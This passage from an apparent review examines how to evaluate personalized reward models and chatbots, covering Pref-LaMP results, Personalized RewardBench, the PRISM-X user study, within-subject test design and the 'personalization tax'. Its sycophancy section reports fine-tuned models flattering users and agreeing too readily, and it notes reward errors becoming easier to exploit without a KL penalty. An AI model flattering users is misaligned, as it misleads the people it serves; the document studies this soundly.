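With the two larger language models, retrieved examples beat the best personalized reward by 1.7 and 2.9 points. The smaller models did better with reward guidance, perhaps because they are worse at learning from examples in a prompt.

The population reward and LoRe's personalized reward produced titles of nearly equal quality at every size, although their accuracies on the comparisons were 85.0% and 65.6%, respectively. This suggests that neither reward changed the wording much. Both produced slightly better titles than the unguided model, but this may be due to something else they share, such as the rule for picking tokens.

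The way the comparisons were made may explain why accuracy mattered so little. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a model can often identify the right title by checking which one fits the abstract, without knowing anything about the author. A language model already writes titles to fit the abstract, so a reward that is good at this check does little to improve them, and its accuracy is weak evidence that it has learned the author's taste.

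The results also don't show how much of the benefit of retrieved examples comes from their being the user's own. Rezk and colleagues didn't test examples from other authors, and a title by someone else in the same field might help almost as much, as Liu and colleagues found when they replaced users' records with those of comparable strangers. ROUGE also penalizes a title the author would have liked but didn't think of.

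The same experiment shows why a reward model shouldn't be used to evaluate responses it helped to produce. The population reward scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time at every language-model size, while their ROUGE scores improved by only 0.3 to 1.6 points. GenARM, a population reward designed to score individual tokens, scored its own titles higher 99.8% of the time with the largest language model, although they were slightly further from the authors' titles than the unguided ones. Across methods, neither these win rates nor reward-model accuracy nor policy accuracy correlated positively with ROUGE-1.

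### Why Personalized RewardBench reports a link

Ma and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that scores on their benchmark predict how well a reward model will work in practice. They ranked six general-purpose reward models by benchmark accuracy, then used each one to pick the best of 16 responses from a small language model and to train that model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. A larger language model, given the list of points each user wanted covered, scored the resulting responses.

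The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and response quality (Spearman's ρ) was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Kendall's τ, calculated from the published rankings, is 0.20 and 0.33, about the same as the correlations that Rezk and colleagues call weak. With only six models, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero.

Ma and colleagues emphasize another measure, NDCG, which mostly rewards putting the best models at the top. Their benchmark scored 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO. The filtered Chatbot Arena and PRISM data from Ryan and colleagues scored 0.66 to 0.70, no better than chance, since a random ranking of six models would average 0.70. The benchmark from Ma and colleagues scored high because it identified the reward model that produced the best responses. A ranking with that model first and the other five in random order would average 0.94. Among those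 five, the correlation was slightly negative.

The two studies can therefore both be right. One benchmark can be better than others at identifying the top model even if accuracy is a poor guide to the other models. The tests also differ in ways that would make a link between accuracy and response quality more likely in the second study. Best-of-16 and PPO use the reward model to score complete responses, as it was trained to do, and the judge applied the same list of points that had defined the benchmark's chosen responses. In Pref-LaMP, the reward model had to guide the choice of individual tokens, and the responses were compared with a text the user had written.

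The six reward models received no information about the user, so their results don't measure the benefit of personalization. They do show that a reward model's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much it improves responses. The least accurate reward model, at 54%, came second in both tests, and PPO with it raised the average quality score from 0.14 to 0.33. PPO with another, which was 66% accurate, lowered the score to 0.08. Ma and colleagues trained without the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy, and leaving it out makes errors in the reward easier to exploit.

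### PRISM-X: asking the people themselves

The most direct test is to let people use a policy trained on their own preferences. For *PRISM-X*, 530 participants from the original PRISM study returned two years later and talked with four models:

- **Generic:** Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, with no further training.
- **Pooled fine-tuning:** the same model trained on all PRISM participants' preferences together.
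- **Individual fine-tuning:** the same model trained on the same preferences, plus ten learned vectors for each participant that the model reads before the prompt.
- **Personalized prompting:** an 8- or 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the participant's demographic details in its prompt, in some cases with a summary of their preferences.

Each participant completed four trials, one for each type of conversation: an open choice of topic, personal values, a controversial subject and emotional wellbeing. The training data had no conversations of the last type. Participants wrote a prompt, saw one response from each model and picked their favorite. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked and rated the conversations, and stated what they would pay for a weekly subscription. The models had anonymous labels and random positions on the screen.

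| | Individual | Pooled | Generic | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of first choice, relative to generic | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1 | 0.80 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 1.14 | 1.02 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Rating out of 100, relative to generic | +5.78 | +4.33 | 0 | −3.61 |
| The same, adjusted for length | +3.26 | +2.54 | 0 | −1.96 |
| Weekly price, relative to generic | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | $0 | −$0.22 |

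Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the generic one, and their advantage didn't differ detectably between types of conversation. The difference between individual and pooled fine-tuning was much smaller. In participants' first choices, the difference was marginal (p = .045 before correction for multiple comparisons, .054 after). The estimate implies that participants choosing between just these two models would pick the individual one 52.8% of the time (95% interval 50.1% to 55.6%). After the full conversations, the same estimate was 51%, and the difference in how often participants ranked each model first was not significant (p = .31). The individual model's average rating was 1.46 points higher (corrected p = .035).

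The rating difference is less certain than that p-value suggests. The pooled model failed to produce a response more often than the others, and the main analysis adjusts for these failures statistically. When Kirk and colleagues instead removed the failed conversations, the individual model led by only 0.9 points. Its lead was 0.7 points when they removed the affected trials and 0.4 when they removed the affected participants. The standard error in the main analysis was 0.7 points, so leads this small could easily be due to chance. The lead in first choices did not shrink in this way.

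### Why the pooled model is the decisive control

Real users who didn't know which model was which chose the individually fine-tuned model first 9.8 percentage points more often than the generic one, and rated it almost six points higher. Pooled fine-tuning produced three-quarters of that rating gain with the same base model and preference data, and didn't use anyone's identity. Without the pooled model, the study would have looked like a clear success for personalization.

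The small remaining difference may not come from information about the user, because the individual model also had extra parameters and a different training objective. No participant tried a model with another person's vectors. Training also produced vectors for a generic user, which the model can use for new users. Testing the model with those vectors would have been the policy equivalent of setting a reward model's user terms to zero.

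The study could also understate the potential of personalization. The preferences were two years old, most participants had supplied few of them, and people's prompts already reveal something about their tastes to a pooled model. The average may also hide users who gained a lot, and four trials per person are too few to identify them.

Personalized prompting did worst in Kirk and colleagues' test, but on Pref-LaMP, putting examples in the prompt did best with the larger models. Those personalized prompts described the user in general, with demographic details and a summary, while the Pref-LaMP prompts included an author's earlier titles, which are examples of the task itself. Kirk and colleagues also caution that they used fairly small models and didn't optimize the prompts, so their result may not apply to the best current chatbots.

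### Length and sycophancy

The fine-tuned models' first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for personalized prompting. The odds that a participant chose a response rose by a factor of 1.57 with each additional 100 characters. Adjusting for length almost eliminated the pooled model's advantage over the generic model in first choices and reduced the individual model's advantage from 1.46 to 1.14. It also removed most of the penalty for personalized prompting.

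After adjusting for length, the gap between individual and pooled fine-tuning stayed about the same in first choices and halved to 0.7 points in ratings. In the final rankings, the two models became equally likely to come first. Length therefore doesn't explain the whole difference, but what remains is inconsistent across measures.

Adjusting for length can also hide a real benefit. If a model learned that one person likes detail and another likes brief answers, and wrote accordingly, length would be part of the personalization, but the adjustment assumes that length affects everyone's preferences equally. A better test would limit all models to similar lengths in some trials and leave length unrestricted in others.

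Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic: they agreed too readily and flattered the user. GPT-5.4 graded the conversations from 1 to 10, and the two fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy than the other two. They scored 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking, or acting like a friend instead of a tool, and 0.46 points higher for specific, tailored content.

Participants gave higher ratings when models showed more of any of the three traits. For conversations of equal length, one more point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. If that relationship is causal, the half-point increase in sycophancy added about 1.1 points to the fine-tuned models' ratings. The increase occurred with both pooled and individual fine-tuning, so it isn't specific to personalization. Still, a higher rating after a few minutes may partly reflect flattery. Kirk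 and colleagues warn that flattery could be harmful in the longer term, but their experiment didn't measure longer-term effects.

### Designing a within-subject test

In a within-subject test, each person judges all the models, so the comparison isn't affected by some people rating more generously than others. A stricter version of *PRISM-X* would give every participant at least three models: one fitted to them, one fitted to someone else and a population model trained on the same data. As with reward models, a claim of personalization is justified only if the person's own model beats both of the others.

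Pairing participants makes the comparison with someone else's model fairer. If A and B each rate both of their models, and R_A(π_B) is A's rating of the model fitted to B, the effect of the match is

match = ½ [R_A(π_A) − R_A(π_B) + R_B(π_B) − R_B(π_A)]

Suppose user A scores A's model 75 and B's model 65, while user B scores A's model 70 and B's model 66. Both prefer A's model, so it is probably better in general. A scores their own model 10 points above the other, and B scores their own 4 points below, so the match is ½(10 − 4) = 3 points. A's model may be better because A supplied more data, but that advantage raises A's difference and lowers B's by the same amount, so it cancels.

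Hiding the models' names doesn't fully blind participants, because a response that mentions the user's job or hometown reveals which model is personalized. People may also like such a response because it seems personal, so evaluators can analyze these responses separately. In *PRISM-X*, participants judged the response they liked most to be the most personalized in 79.4% of first-turn trials. Asking whether a response feels personal therefore adds little independent evidence.

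Each trial should randomize the order or position of the responses. Participants in *PRISM-X* ranked the model in the last position best 28.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Position had a much larger effect on users simulated by GPT-4o. After holding their own conversations, these simulated users ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last in 7.2%. When GPT-4o judged the participants' conversations, it ranked the individual and pooled models in the opposite order from the participants, so simulated judges can't replace people in a comparison this close.

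Repeating trials with new prompts shows whether a person's preference for one model persists across topics, and repeating a few identical comparisons measures how consistent that person is. The sample-size formula from the section on statistical power also applies here. In a forced choice between two models, every result favors one of them, so d is 1, and δ is the difference between their shares of the choices. Detecting a true 52.8% preference with 80% power takes about 2,500 independent choices. *PRISM-X* had about 2,100 trials, but participants ranked one of the two fine-tuned models first in only about 60% of them. Comparing those two models directly would have given more information about the difference between them.

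If a user prefers the personalized model 70% of the time, about 41 choices are enough to detect that preference. A test of that size could therefore identify users who benefit strongly but not those who benefit slightly.

### Losses in safety and reasoning

A policy that users prefer may have become worse in ways they don't notice during the test. Dong and colleagues call such losses the personalization tax. They took a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well, trained it further on individual users' preferences, and tested it on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models.

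After training on Reddit TL;DR, the reward models were about as accurate as before, both at predicting users' choices and on safety and reasoning. After training on PersonalLLM or P-SOUPS, they predicted users' choices much better but did substantially worse on safety and reasoning, by up to 20%.

Both datasets with large losses use simulated preferences, so the losses might be smaller with real users. The experiment also didn't establish that personalization caused the losses, because training a reward model on any narrow set of preferences can make it forget other things. To measure how much of the loss comes from personalization, evaluators would train a population model on the same amount of data and subtract its losses from those of the individual models.

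These losses, like the gains in accuracy, are in a reward model's judgments and may not carry over to a policy's responses. A personalized policy needs its own tests on harmful requests and on problems with known answers, with each user's settings switched on. Evaluators should report the worst results for any user as well as the average.
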